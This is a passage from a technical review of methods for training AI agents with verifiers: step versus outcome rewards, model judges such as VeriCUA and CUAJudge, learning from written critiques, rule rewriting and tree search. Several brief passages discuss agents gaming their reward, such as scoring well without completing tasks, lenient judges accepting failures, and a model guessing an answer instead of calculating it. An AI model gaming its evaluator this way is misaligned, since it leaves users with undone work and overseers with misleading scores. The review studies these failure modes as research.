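All these methods assume that a score for the whole attempt leaves out something valuable. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, examine this assumption mathematically. In their main setting, the learner has a fixed set of $n$ attempts of $H$ steps each, collected by some earlier policy. Every step has a true reward, but the learner sees only the total. It picks, from a set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate functions, the step reward $\hat{r}$ whose totals best fit the observed ones by least squares. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the following then holds for any policy $\pi$:

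$$|J_{\hat{r}}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

The left side is the error in predicting how well $\pi$ does, and $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant factor. $C$ measures coverage as the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often $\pi$ takes an action in a state to how often the earlier policy did. The learner can pass the estimated step rewards to any algorithm that expects real ones. Step-by-step scores therefore save at most a factor that grows polynomially with the length of the attempt, whereas many researchers had expected an exponential gap.

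The result is surprising because errors can cancel. An estimate that is 0.5 too high on one step and 0.5 too low on another gives the right total even though both steps are wrong. The proof uses the Markov property, which says that the future depends only on the current state, not on how the agent reached it. If many different attempts pass through the same state, an error made before it cannot cancel the later errors in every attempt, so some totals will be wrong.

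The theorem also assumes that the true step reward is fixed and is among the candidates, but for language-model agents the coverage condition is more doubtful. Jia and colleagues note that when a model adds tokens to its context, each state contains everything written so far, so the last state contains the whole attempt. $C$ then compares the probabilities of entire attempts and can grow exponentially with their length. The same problem largely applies to an agent that keeps its history in context, so the theorem guarantees little for such an agent.

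The guarantee is also limited to data collected in advance, whereas GRPO has the agent produce new attempts as it learns. For that setting, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that learns from totals alone with a number of attempts polynomial in $H$, under a related coverage condition. But the paper also constructs a two-step problem in which totals require a number of attempts exponential in $d$, the dimension of the reward function, while step rewards require only about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy. Outcome scores are therefore not always enough when an agent explores for itself.

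Jia and colleagues also prove that a developer can use any policy's advantage function as a step reward without changing which policy is best. The advantages along an attempt add up, on average, to the improvement over that policy, so maximising their sum maximises the improvement. Rewarding each step with the chance of success after the action, which the fraction of successful continuations estimates, can change which policy is best. Adding up these chances counts the same eventual success at every step, which can favour an agent that stays where success looks likely over one that succeeds. Jia and colleagues construct a case where the resulting policy falls short of the best by at least a third of the maximum reward. TREEPS-RAG avoids this problem because it subtracts baselines and uses the result to weight single steps, not as a reward to add up.

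### DigiRL, an early case on phones

In 2024, when general-purpose models were far worse at operating phones than they are now, Bai and colleagues used a model's verdicts to train a 1.3-billion-parameter agent to follow instructions on emulated Android phones. A typical task was to open a shop's website, search for a product and select the first entry. The live pages kept changing, so hand-written checks would have stopped working. Instead, Gemini 1.5 Pro judged from the screen whether the agent had completed the task, with a few human-labelled attempts in its prompt as examples. The agent received a reward of 1 for an accepted attempt and 0 for a rejected one.

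The agent began as a model trained on human demonstrations. It then learned from about 500 recorded attempts of its own, followed by about 1,000 new ones, with up to 64 emulators running at once. The update was simpler than GRPO. One value function estimated how hard each instruction was, and the system favored successful attempts at instructions where this function predicted failure. From those attempts, it kept the actions whose step advantage exceeded $1/H$ and trained the model to imitate them. It discarded the other actions, so no update directly lowered their probability.

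| Success on test instructions | Web shopping | General |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human demonstrations | 17.7% | 14.6% |
| Imitating accepted attempts | 57.8% | 61.5% |
| DigiRL | 67.2% | 71.9% |

Most of the gain came from training the agent on its own attempts after the verifier had judged them, since imitating the accepted attempts was enough to raise success on web shopping to 57.8%. The value functions and the choice of tasks added roughly another ten points. The agent improved most consistently at recovering from its own mistakes. The model trained on demonstrations once opened voice input by accident and never got out of it. Such situations are rare in human demonstrations but common in an agent's own attempts.

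The same Gemini evaluator also produced the test results, which would be a serious flaw if the agent had learned to score well without completing the tasks. Bai and colleagues checked the evaluator against human judges and found that the success rates differed by less than three percentage points for almost all of the agents. Each test set had only 96 instructions.

The experiments also show that the gains from a weight update can fade. An agent trained on data from the first days of June 2024 gradually got worse between 7 and 11 June as websites and apps changed. A copy that kept training on new attempts did not decline.

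### VeriCUA, a judge that opens the application

Screenshots may not show whether the agent saved its work or changed a setting, so Wang, Lu and colleagues let their verifier, VeriCUA, use the computer after the agent has stopped. A small vision-language model, the judge, reads the task, the agent's actions and the latest screenshots, then writes three to five checks and marks each as satisfied, violated or unresolved. The verdict is success if all checks are satisfied and failure if any is violated. Otherwise, the judge sends the unresolved checks to the probe, a separate model that clicks through the live application to find evidence and is instructed not to save, edit or delete anything. The probe gets at most two rounds of up to 15 steps each.

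The wording of a check can affect whether a probe is able to confirm it. In one task, the agent had to disable the Presenter Console in a presentation program. VeriCUA's check named the setting and its menu, and the probe confirmed the change in two steps. A baseline judge's check named only the setting, and the same probe searched for nine steps without finding it. Prompting a stronger model did little to improve such choices. Untrained judges ranging from a 4-billion-parameter model to GPT-5.4 all agreed with the benchmarks' scripts on 68% to 70% of attempts, averaged over three benchmarks.

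Wang, Lu and colleagues therefore trained the judge too. It first imitated about 1,270 verifications by a larger model, Kimi-K2.6, all of which had reached the verdict of the OSWorld script. It then practised on new attempts by four different agents at 280 OSWorld tasks. GRPO was not an option, because it needs several tries from the same starting point. The judge starts from whatever state the agent left behind, a replay may not reproduce that state, and the probe's own clicks alter it. The judge gets one try per attempt, and its advantage comes from comparing its reward with the rewards for other attempts in the same batch:

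| Judge's verdict | Without the probe | With the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Unresolved or invalid | −1.0 | −1.0 |

The judge learns from these rewards when to probe. Let $p_0$ be the chance that a verdict from the screenshots is right and $p_1$ the chance after a probe. If the judge always reaches a verdict, its expected reward is $1.7p_0 - 0.7$ without the probe and $p_1 - 0.3$ with it. If a probe would make the verdict 90% reliable, probing raises the expected reward only when $p_0$ is below about 76%.

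Training raised the 4-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the scripts from 73.7% to 82.0% on OSWorld, and from 69.6% to 74.1% on average with two benchmarks it had not trained on. Without the extra evidence from the probe, agreement on OSWorld was only 74.1%. GPT-5.4 reached 81.9% on OSWorld with the same probe, and VeriCUA's lead on average comes from the mobile and web benchmarks. On the web benchmark it agreed with the scripts only 62.8% of the time.

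To find out whether a better judge trains a better agent, Wang, Lu and colleagues froze the judge and used its verdicts as rewards for a 4-billion-parameter agent. The agent practised on 206 OSWorld tasks that each involve a single application, with GRPO and eight attempts per task. They then counted the tasks that it solved at least once in four attempts. Converted from their percentages, the counts are:

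| Source of the reward | 206 practised tasks | 74 multi-application tasks | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 110 | 13 | 123 |
| Verdicts from screenshots only | 112 | 15 | 127 |
| Untrained judge with probe | 113 | 15 | 128 |
| Trained judge with probe | 115 | 17 | 132 |

Overall success rose from 43.9% to 47.1%. On the multi-application tasks, which the agent had never practised, it rose from 17.6% to 23.0%. The rows are in the order one would hope for, but the total gain is nine tasks, and the trained judge is only four tasks ahead of the untrained one. Differences this small could easily come from chance.

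Logs from the agent's training complicate the explanation, because the judge used the probe in only about 4% of cases. The agent therefore learned almost entirely from verdicts on screenshots, and any advantage of the trained judge must come largely from reading the same screenshots better. Its verdicts matched the scripts 81.4% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the untrained judge, and it rejected fewer real successes. Most of its remaining errors must have been failed attempts that it accepted. Such leniency can teach an agent bad habits, and *OSReward* (2026) also found it in the best current judges.

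### Verdicts in place of scripts

Wang, Lu and colleagues did not train an agent on the OSWorld scripts, so they could not measure how much a developer loses by using a model's verdict instead. Wan and colleagues made that comparison by training two agents with GRPO on three parts of OSWorld (the Chrome browser, the presentation program Impress and operating-system tasks) and changing only the source of the reward. The scripts graded the test tasks in every case.

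| Source of the reward | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld scripts | 22.9% | 30.2% |
| CUAJudge | 24.5% | 25.1% |
| OS-Themis | 22.5% | 25.6% |
| SeekJudge | 28.0% | 31.6% |

Agents trained on SeekJudge's scores did better than agents trained on the scripts by 3.3 points on average, with a standard error of 1.15 points, even though the scripts also graded the test. On the training tasks, the scripts produced the highest success rate, 56% against 49% for SeekJudge with the Qwen agent. With only 12 to 24 training tasks in each part, agents trained on the scripts may have overfitted to those tasks. SeekJudge's graded scores may also have helped, since they can rank eight failed attempts, while a pass-or-fail script gives them all 0 and the agent learns nothing. The two other model-based judges, CUAJudge and OS-Themis, fell about five points short of the scripts with the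 Qwen agent, so not every model-based judge is a good substitute for scripts.

Xue and colleagues developed CUAJudge and used it where no scripts were available for training. Their agent explores an application, a generator writes tasks based on what the agent found, and CUAJudge scores the attempts. It breaks each task into key points, compares the initial and final states, and must cite a screenshot or an action as evidence for each point. In their tests, it agreed with human judges 93% of the time. People who reviewed 144 of the generated tasks found 94% of them meaningful and possible to carry out.

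Across six applications, including a spreadsheet, an email program and an astronomy viewer, this training raised success by 3 to 29 percentage points. The benchmarks' own scripts measured the gains, so they do not depend on the judgments of CUAJudge, the verifier used in training. The method also addresses the decline Bai and colleagues saw on changing websites. Software updates, a move to Windows or a lower screen resolution cut an agent's success by up to 51% in relative terms, and further training in the changed environment recovered much of the loss without anyone writing new tasks or checks.

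## The case for training on the verifier's words

A model-based verifier often produces much more text than training uses. VeriCUA's judge and CUAJudge both explained their verdicts in text, but only a number was used to update the agent's weights. Researchers who train on text feedback want to use the explanations too. If a judge has already written that the agent never compared prices, the agent should not need hundreds of accepted and rejected purchases to learn this.

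### Two faults with the same score

*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes two critiques that might both become a score of 0.8. One is of a correct but redundant answer, which needs cutting, and the other is of a compact answer full of typos, which needs proofreading. In the phone-case example, an agent that buys the cheapest case without noticing that it is transparent has to learn to read product descriptions, while an agent that buys an opaque case without comparing prices has to learn to sort the list. Both score 0.

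Luo and colleagues add that some feedback, such as a user's "I'm not sure, maybe try again?", has no natural score. Scores from different tasks are also hard to put on one scale. A model gets praise more easily on simple maths than on a difficult game, so a model trained on both gets uneven rewards.

The case for numbers is that a computer can add, average and rank them. The policy gradient raises the average score directly. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, concede that GRPO's advantages are unbiased for this purpose, while their own text-derived advantages are biased because these depend on how the model reads the feedback. Critiques are also hard to compare. Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Language Actor-Critic*, have to assume that the critiques of all possible actions can be ranked, for instance by how favourable they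 sound. Even Luo and colleagues use numbers to prepare their data. They drop tasks on which the model's eight answers were all right or all wrong, and use the critic's scores to decide which feedback counts as positive.

Feedback is also usually missing once the model is in use. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model answer, read a critique and answer again, and used GRPO to train it on both answers. On a logic puzzle called Knights and Knaves, its first answers were right 35% of the time, compared with 37% after ordinary GRPO. The model had learned to use a critique but had not become better at answering without one. On another puzzle, Binary Matrix, the same approach raised first-answer accuracy from 12.5% to 95%, so the method can work. But a developer who wants the gains to last without feedback needs a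 more direct way to train them into the weights.

### The model as its own teacher

Self-distillation uses one model in two roles. The student sees only the task, while the teacher is the same model with the feedback added to its context. In Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), the method of Hübotter and colleagues, an update has four steps:

1. The student attempts the task.
2. The environment or a judge returns text about the attempt, such as an error message.
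3. The system adds this text to the context and computes how probable each token of the same attempt would now be. It does not generate a new attempt.
4. The update moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's.

Write $q$ for the task, $c$ for the feedback and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens of the attempt before position $t$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_t \text{KL}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q, y_{<t}) \,\Big\|\, \text{stopgrad}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q, c, y_{<t})\big]\Big)$$

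The KL divergence measures how far the student's probabilities for the next token are from the teacher's. The stopgrad operator keeps the teacher fixed during the update, since otherwise the teacher could drift towards the student and learn to ignore the feedback. Minimising this loss amounts to a policy gradient in which each possible next token $\hat{y}$ has its own advantage:

$$A_t(\hat{y}) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\hat{y} \mid q, c, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(\hat{y} \mid q, y_{<t})}$$

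As a made-up example, suppose that on the results page the student gives a probability of 0.6 to clicking the first case and 0.1 to opening the sort menu. With the comment about prices in its context, the model gives them 0.2 and 0.5. The advantages are log(0.2/0.6) ≈ −1.10 for the click and log(0.5/0.1) ≈ +1.61 for the menu. Training on this one failed attempt thus makes sorting more probable, even though the agent never sorted. GRPO could have done this only after an attempt in which the agent happened to sort and succeeded.

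Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on 131 recent contest problems from the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, with runtime errors and failed tests as feedback. The accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from 27.9% to 48.8% with SDPO and to 41.2% with an improved version of GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter of the attempts. The feedback came from a random half of the tests used to measure accuracy, which inflates both methods' scores but keeps the comparison between them fair.

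SDPO differs from GRPO both in using text and in giving each token its own advantage. When Hübotter and colleagues averaged the advantages into one number per answer, SDPO still beat GRPO, so the text helps even without finer credit assignment. However, accuracy after 60 training steps was only 39.9% with error messages alone, compared with 42.6% with a correct solution from another of the model's attempts and 48.3% with both. Much of the gain therefore depends on the model sometimes solving the problem by itself.

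The tests on science questions and tool calls used correct attempts in place of written feedback. SDPO averaged 70.2% accuracy and GRPO 66.6%. The tool task, in which the model must write the right call to a described program, is the closest to an agent's work, and its results were mixed. SDPO scored 68.5% to GRPO's 67.7% with Qwen3, but 62.1% to GRPO's 65.0% with Olmo3, another small open model. Each answer was a single call, so neither test involved an agent that acts over many steps.

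Song and colleagues use a different kind of self-distillation, in which the model writes a second answer after reading a critique. The update then makes this second answer $y_1$ more or less probable as a first answer to the original task:

$$\nabla \ell = \mathbb{E}\big[A(y_1)\, \nabla \log \pi(y_1 \mid q)\big], \qquad A(y_1) = R(y_1) - \text{mean}\big(R(y_0)\big)$$

$R$ is the ordinary score, and the mean is over the first answers $y_0$. Suppose three of eight first answers are right and the critiques turn all eight into right ones. Subtracting the mean score of the second answers would give each of them an advantage of 1 − 1 = 0, so the model would learn nothing when the feedback works best. Subtracting the mean score of the first answers gives 1 − 0.375 = +0.625. This method needs both kinds of feedback, because the text helps the model find a better answer and the score determines whether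 the model learns from it.

### Predicting the critique

A model can also learn from a critique by trying to predict it. In the second method of Song and colleagues, the model reads a task and an answer, and training raises the probability that it would write the critique $c$ that the critic actually wrote:

$$\ell_{\text{predict}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_h -\log \pi(c_h \mid q_h, y_h)\right]$$

Here $h$ counts the rounds of answer and critique, and $q_h$ is the prompt in that round. Training subtracts this loss, times a constant, from the usual reward objective. The loss includes no corrected answers, but Song and colleagues argue that it can still help a weak model that rarely succeeds. If one attempt in a thousand is right, estimating from rewards which way to change the weights takes on the order of a thousand attempts, whereas every failed attempt comes with a critique the model can learn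 to predict. Learning to predict critiques should build internal representations of what makes an answer wrong, which the model can then use when it answers. Their mathematical argument assumes a fixed set of attempts and a simplified model, so it supports the idea only for the early stage of training.

The learner in their experiments was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The first three rows give the accuracy of first answers, and the last gives a language model's rating of short stories:

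| | Before training | GRPO | Self-distillation | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| LitBench (out of 10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

The gains are very large on the puzzles and 2 to 4 points on competition maths. The critic was a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, nearly thirty times the size of the learner, so its critiques contain a stronger model's knowledge of the task, which GRPO's scores do not. When Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct, self-distillation did clearly worse. This shows that the content of the critiques matters, but not how much of the benefit comes from using words and how much from having a better-informed critic.

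As a side effect, the trained model can critique and revise its own answers without an outside critic. On Knights and Knaves and MATH500, accuracy rose over a few rounds of this and then levelled off.

### Asking for good feedback

Luo and colleagues do away with the reward in the update. Their feedback-conditional policy takes a task together with a piece of feedback and generates the kind of answer that would have drawn that feedback. In the notation used here, their formula is

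$$\pi_\theta(y \mid q, c) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid q)\, p_{\text{env}}(c \mid q, y)$$

The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training, and $p_{\text{env}}(c \mid q, y)$ is the probability that the critic writes $c$ about answer $y$. Suppose the untrained agent buys the first case 80% of the time and compares prices 20% of the time. The critic writes "found the cheapest suitable case" 5% of the time when the agent buys the first case and 90% of the time when it compares prices. Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 for buying the first case and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for comparing prices. By Bayes' rule, an agent that conditions on this comment therefore compares prices 0.18/(0.04 + 0.18) ≈ 82% of the time.

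Training the policy doesn't require calculating these probabilities. The developer collects answers and critiques of them, places each critique before its task, and trains the model to reproduce the answer that was critiqued. Bad answers are useful too, because the model learns from them what kind of answer goes with bad feedback. After training, the user puts positive feedback before a new task to request a good answer. In a second stage, the model generates answers under positive feedback, the critic writes new critiques of them, and training continues on the new pairs.

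Luo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on maths problems, with the small model GPT-5-nano as critic. The first stage raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 27.0% to 28.8%, below the 30.4% from imitating correct answers. The second stage raised it to 38.7%, compared with 38.4% for GRPO. The model had learned to use the feedback, because asking it for an answer that deserved the feedback "incoherent and incomplete" lowered its accuracy on MATH500 from 68.5% to 17.1%.

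This is the most direct test of critiques against scores, because the same critic wrote the critiques and gave GRPO its scores. The two methods effectively tied, differing by only 0.3 points, while a routine training choice, the number of prompts per batch, moved the new method's accuracy by 3.4 points. Discarding the text therefore made very little difference to GRPO's accuracy here. Maths may favour scores, though, because an answer is right or wrong and the critic has less to add. Luo and colleagues tested only single answers and left multi-turn interaction to future work.

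### A critic that describes the future

Hong and colleagues designed their method, Natural Language Actor-Critic (NLAC), for agents that act over many steps. An ordinary value function learns through the Bellman backup, which sets the value of an action equal to its immediate reward plus the value of what follows:

$$Q(s_t, a_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + \mathbb{E}\big[Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})\big]$$

The right side needs only one real step, because the function's own estimate stands in for the rest of the attempt. NLAC does the same with descriptions. A critic predicts in a few sentences what will happen after an action, and it learns from one step at a time:

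1. The agent takes action $a_t$ and reaches state $s_{t+1}$.
2. From $s_{t+1}$, the critic describes the likely future.
3. The model merges the new state, the reward and this description into one text, with more emphasis on the immediate next state.
4. Training makes the critic more likely to produce the merged text when it sees only $s_t$ and $a_t$.

If the agent clicks the first phone case, the critic might learn to predict that the agent will reach a product page, order without having seen other prices, and probably fail. From one or more such predictions, the model writes a critique of the click. A refinement policy then reads the state, the action and the critique, and proposes a better action $a_t^r$, such as opening the sort menu. The last step trains the agent to choose this action without seeing the critique:

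$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{policy}} = -\log \pi_\theta(a_t^r \mid s_t)$$

The same language model is used for all these roles, with a different prompt for each. Hong and colleagues prove that the trained critic ranks actions correctly and that the agent approaches the best policy, assuming that the text preserves the relevant information and that the refinement policy always improves the action. They call the second assumption strong.

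Two models were trained on Twenty Questions and on τ-bench, where an agent serves customers by talking to them and changing orders in a database. The τ-bench training used only retail cases, so the airline cases test whether the skill transfers. PPO is an older reinforcement-learning method with a learned value function.

| Success rate | Twenty Questions | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters* | | | |
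| PPO | 17.2% | 31% | 14% |
| GRPO | 18.4% | 32% | 11% |
| Self-distillation | 10.4% | 24% | 14% |
| NLAC | 26.0% | 42% | 22% |
| *QwQ, 32 billion parameters* | | | |
| PPO | 24.0% | 52% | 41% |
| GRPO | 25.6% | 49% | 39% |
| Self-distillation | 26.8% | 35% | 29% |
| NLAC | 32.1% | 56% | 43% |

Hong and colleagues report that NLAC improves on standard reinforcement learning by 30% on Twenty Questions and retail. That fits the retail result for the smaller model, but with the larger model NLAC beats PPO on retail by only 4 points, a relative gain of 8%. On difficult maths problems, where the agent takes a single action, NLAC did no better than the best alternative with either model.

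Of the papers on these four ways of using text to update weights, only NLAC tests its own method on agents that act over many steps. Self-distillation did poorly in NLAC's comparison, but the version used there gave the teacher four other attempts as context instead of a critique or an error message, so the result doesn't rule out SDPO for agents.

Hong and colleagues also checked how well their critic predicts success. Another model converted its critiques into probabilities, which explained 33% of the variation in retail results, compared with 41% for an ordinary numerical critic. The numerical critic therefore predicted success better, and the text helped by suggesting what to do instead. When the same kind of critic only chose among several actions the agent had proposed, the smaller model's success rate on retail was 29%, compared with 42% when the refinement policy could write a new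 action.

### Rewriting the instructions instead

Many developers can't change a model's weights but can change its instructions. A critic can read finished attempts and turn what went wrong into general rules, which every later run receives. *TextualRL* (Huai, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) groups attempts by task, as GRPO does. The agent attempts each task four times under the same instructions. If some attempts succeed and others fail, an optimizer model looks for the earliest difference in behaviour between them and proposes at most one rule. If all attempts at a task succeed or all fail, it looks for a pattern shared with other such tasks.

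The optimizer then checks each proposal against observations from the whole batch. For example, if a proposed rule requires the agent to output only the answer, but another run succeeded with an explanation next to the answer, the optimizer narrows the rule. The system makes at most four edits at a time and keeps them only if the success rate on a separate set of validation tasks rises.

This raised GPT-5.5's average score across six benchmarks from 58.8% to 83.2%, and Qwen3.8-27B's from 55.6% to 71.0%. It beat SkillOpt, the best earlier method for editing instructions, by only 0.9 and 3.2 points, so most of the benefit comes from optimising the instructions at all, and only a little from this way of doing it. On one of the six benchmarks, ALFWorld, which simulates many-step household chores in text, the success rate rose from 83.6% to 95.5% with GPT-5.5 and from 50.8% to 84.3% with Qwen3.8-27B.

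Ray and Goyal (2026), in *From Agent Failures to Text Policies*, had reached a much less hopeful result in July. They gave two 7-billion-parameter models short rules for eight kinds of text game. Rules written by people raised success from 15.6% to 20.6%, a gain of 5.0 points (95% interval 1.9 to 9.4), so the models could follow good advice. The people who wrote the rules also chose which rule applied to which game, so this is close to a best case. Rules that the system derived from step-by-step records of the agent's own runs scored 1.9 points below the original instructions. GEPA, an established method that searches over many prompt versions, gained 1.3 points, but the interval included zero.

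Ray and Goyal read 32 of the generated rules. Seven were sound strategies based on what had happened, nine were too generic to be useful, and the other sixteen were shortcuts, wrong or malformed.

Both papers find that instructions can help an agent, but they reach different conclusions about whether a model can write them. Both test GEPA, which raised a 4-billion-parameter agent from 30.6% to 60.4% on ALFWorld in Huai and colleagues' experiments, so the small size of the agents is unlikely to fully explain the difference. The model that writes the rules probably matters more. Huai and colleagues normally used GPT-5.5 for this, while Ray and Goyal's GEPA test had each 7-billion-parameter model reflect on its own runs. But Qwen3.8-27B still gained 14.1 points when it wrote its own rules, so the writer need not be stronger than the agent if both are fairly capable. Ray and Goyal's single-rule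 tests also allowed each model at most 80 words per kind of game, whereas TextualRL revises its instructions over four passes through the training tasks.

Keeping only edits that raise the validation score doesn't fully protect against bad rules. On OfficeQA, a set of questions about business documents, the validation score reached 62.5% while accuracy on new tasks stayed around 47%.

### When the words mislead

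A wrong critique does more harm in some of these methods than in others. SDPO's loss contains no reward, so it relies on the teacher doing better with the feedback than the student does without it. If a judge wrongly writes that the right phone case was too expensive, the teacher becomes less likely to choose it, and the student learns to do the same. In the self-distillation of Song and colleagues, whether the model learns from the revised answer still depends on a score, so an independent scorer can catch the mistake. Their other method has less protection because it trains the model to reproduce critiques, including wrong ones. A model-based judge that approves flawed work is also a much less dependable source of feedback than the errors and failed tests in SDPO's coding experiments, which recorded what the program did.

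The teacher must also be able to use the feedback. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, SDPO did worse than GRPO. Including the failed attempt in the feedback caused a different problem. The teacher tended to repeat the attempt, and the student's accuracy fell from 48.3% to 44.5%.

Accurate feedback can also make training unstable. When Luo and colleagues included praise for conciseness in the positive comments, the model wrote shorter answers, was praised for them, and learned to write still shorter ones. Training remained unstable until they removed comments about length.

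A critique may also give away the answer. If it names the seventh case in the list as the cheapest, the teacher can click that case at once, and a student that copies the click learns to guess instead of sorting. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, deliberately used full solutions as feedback on 738 very hard maths problems. GRPO learned nothing because no attempt succeeded. Their self-distillation method, DistIL, improved results on other competition problems, while plain imitation of the solutions mostly made the model worse. Revealed answers can therefore teach something general in maths, where the model can derive the answer from the question. A shopping agent has to look up the prices, so it may not be able to work out what its teacher was told.

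SDPO's answers to chemistry questions give some reason for concern, even though the task involves no actions. They were up to eleven times shorter than GRPO's and more often correct, which Hübotter and colleagues take as a sign of efficient reasoning. But in the example they print, the model skips the calculation and picks the correct option as "a reasonable estimate". Its teacher had seen correct solutions during training.

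Agrawal and colleagues also prove that learning from a better teacher can lower the student's score. The following invented numbers show how this could happen in the phone case after the critique "this was not the cheapest":

| | Score | Student | Teacher | Student after a small update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest opaque case | 1 | 10% | 50% | 14% |
| Opaque but too expensive | 0.5 | 60% | 1% | 48% |
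| Cheap but transparent | 0 | 30% | 49% | 38% |
| Expected score | | 0.40 | 0.505 | 0.38 |

The teacher almost never buys the expensive case, so SDPO's loss mainly pushes the student away from it. Most of the probability removed from that case goes to the transparent one, which the student already preferred to the right one. Enough updates towards this teacher would still bring the expected score to 0.505, but the teacher changes during training. DistIL instead raises each action's probability in proportion to the teacher's, which moves the student straight towards the teacher. Moving one tenth of the way would raise the expected score to 0.41.

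Self-distillation can also correct the wrong step. SDPO compares the student and teacher at each token but ignores how earlier choices led there. If the agent's search query leaves out the word "opaque", the student and teacher may differ only on the results page, where no good choice is left. The update then changes the click but not the query. DistIL also counts later differences between the student and teacher when it updates earlier tokens. It scored 48.2% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 46.7% for SDPO and 40.5% for GRPO in the same experiments, though these were again single answers.

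Finding the step where an agent went wrong may not be enough to produce a useful written rule. Ray and Goyal returned their games to that step and compared two actions from there, which shows directly which one was better. The resulting rules still scored 1.3 points below the original instructions. A useful rule also has to state when the better action applies, and the model often copied a detail of that one game or wrote advice too broad to be true.

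## The case for searching over ranked actions

Search uses the verifier to choose among the actions the agent proposes and leaves the agent itself unchanged, whereas written feedback and training are both meant to change what the agent would do.

The argument for searching starts with compounding errors. Suppose a task takes ten steps, the agent's first idea is right 90% of the time at each step, and one wrong step ruins the run. The agent then succeeds in $0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$ of runs. If comparing several proposals raised its accuracy per step to 97%, it would succeed in $0.97^{10} \approx 74\%$. Backtracking helps further, because a wrong step then wastes time instead of ruining the run.

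Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, add that a language model samples its actions from a probability distribution, so the first action it draws may not be its best. In the phone-case task, 20 draws might include 13 clicks on the first product and 5 on the sort menu. An agent that acts on a single draw will probably click the product, whereas one that searches would consider both. But searching can't lead the agent to sort the list if it never proposes doing so. This may be why choosing among proposals did worse than rewriting them in Hong and colleagues' customer-service experiments.

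### Scoring a page or scoring a click

A verifier can score the state that an action leads to, after the system has executed the action, or it can score the action beforehand. The usual symbols are $V(s)$ for the value of a state and $Q(s, a)$ for the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$. If the same action always has the same result $T(s, a)$, and the only reward comes at the end of the task, then a perfect verifier would give both the same number:

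$$Q(s, a) = V(T(s, a))$$

Real verifiers are not perfect, and only a state score can draw on the result of an action. *Language Models can Self-Improve at State-Value Estimation for Better Search* (Mendes and Ritter, 2025) gives the example of a close button, which might exit the current view or abandon the whole workflow. Scoring the state after the click lets the verifier take into account which happened. However, the system has to visit the website for every candidate action and restore the earlier page between visits. It also carries out every candidate for real, even one that places an order.

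The verifier can score an action before the system executes it, using only the current page and the proposed click. Scoring five candidates takes at most a few model calls, and the system executes only the best one, so the other four have no effect on the website. However, the verifier has to predict what each click will do. It can't determine from the results page whether the first phone case is opaque if that detail appears only on the product page. It also has to recognise a destructive action from its description, without seeing the result.

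State scores therefore suit a simulated shop that the system can reset, while action scores suit a live account with a stored credit card if the verifier's predictions are good.

### Best-first search

Koh and colleagues score states. Their search treats the current page as the root of a tree in which every branch is an action and every node is the page it leads to. The pages that the search has found but not yet explored form the frontier, a list ordered by score. Four settings limit the size of the tree, with the values from their main experiments in brackets:

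- the branching factor $b$ is the number of actions tried from each page (5)
- the depth $d$ limits how far a branch can extend (5)
- the budget $c$ is the number of pages the search may score before it must commit (20)
- the threshold $\theta$ is a score high enough to end the search early

The search repeats these steps:

1. It takes the page with the highest score from the frontier and brings the website to that page.
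2. The value function scores the page. If this is the best score so far, the system remembers the page.
3. If the score reaches $\theta$ or the budget has run out, the search stops and the agent moves to the best page found.
4. Otherwise, if the branch has not reached its maximum depth, the system samples 20 responses from the agent, counts how often each action occurs and keeps the five most frequent.
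5. The pages that these actions lead to join the frontier.

After moving to the best page, the agent can start a new search from there. In the experiments, it could take at most five actions in total.

The value function is a prompted model, GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. It reads the task, the screenshots, the earlier actions and the web address, then decides whether the agent has succeeded. If not, it also decides whether the agent is on track. Success counts as 1, being on track as 0.5 and any other failure as 0. Koh and colleagues sample 20 such judgements for each page and average them:

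$$v = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20} v_i, \qquad v_i \in \{0,\ 0.5,\ 1\}$$

For example, four verdicts of success, ten of "on track" and six of failure give $(4 + 5)/20 = 0.45$. Averaging makes the scale finer and reduces the noise from single judgements.

Each new page enters the frontier with the score of its parent, the page it came from, and receives its own score only when the search returns to it. Koh and colleagues chose this because scoring each new page immediately would require more backtracking, which is slow. The browser's back button may lose text the agent has typed or its position on the page, so the system backtracks by resetting the site to its starting point and repeating every action that led to the target page.

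### A small tree for the phone case

Suppose the agent has to put the cheapest opaque phone case in the cart and may not order it, so the system can undo everything it does. The branching factor is 2, the threshold is 0.9, and the other settings are as above. If two pages have the same score, the search takes the one whose action the agent proposed more often. All the judgements in the table are invented:

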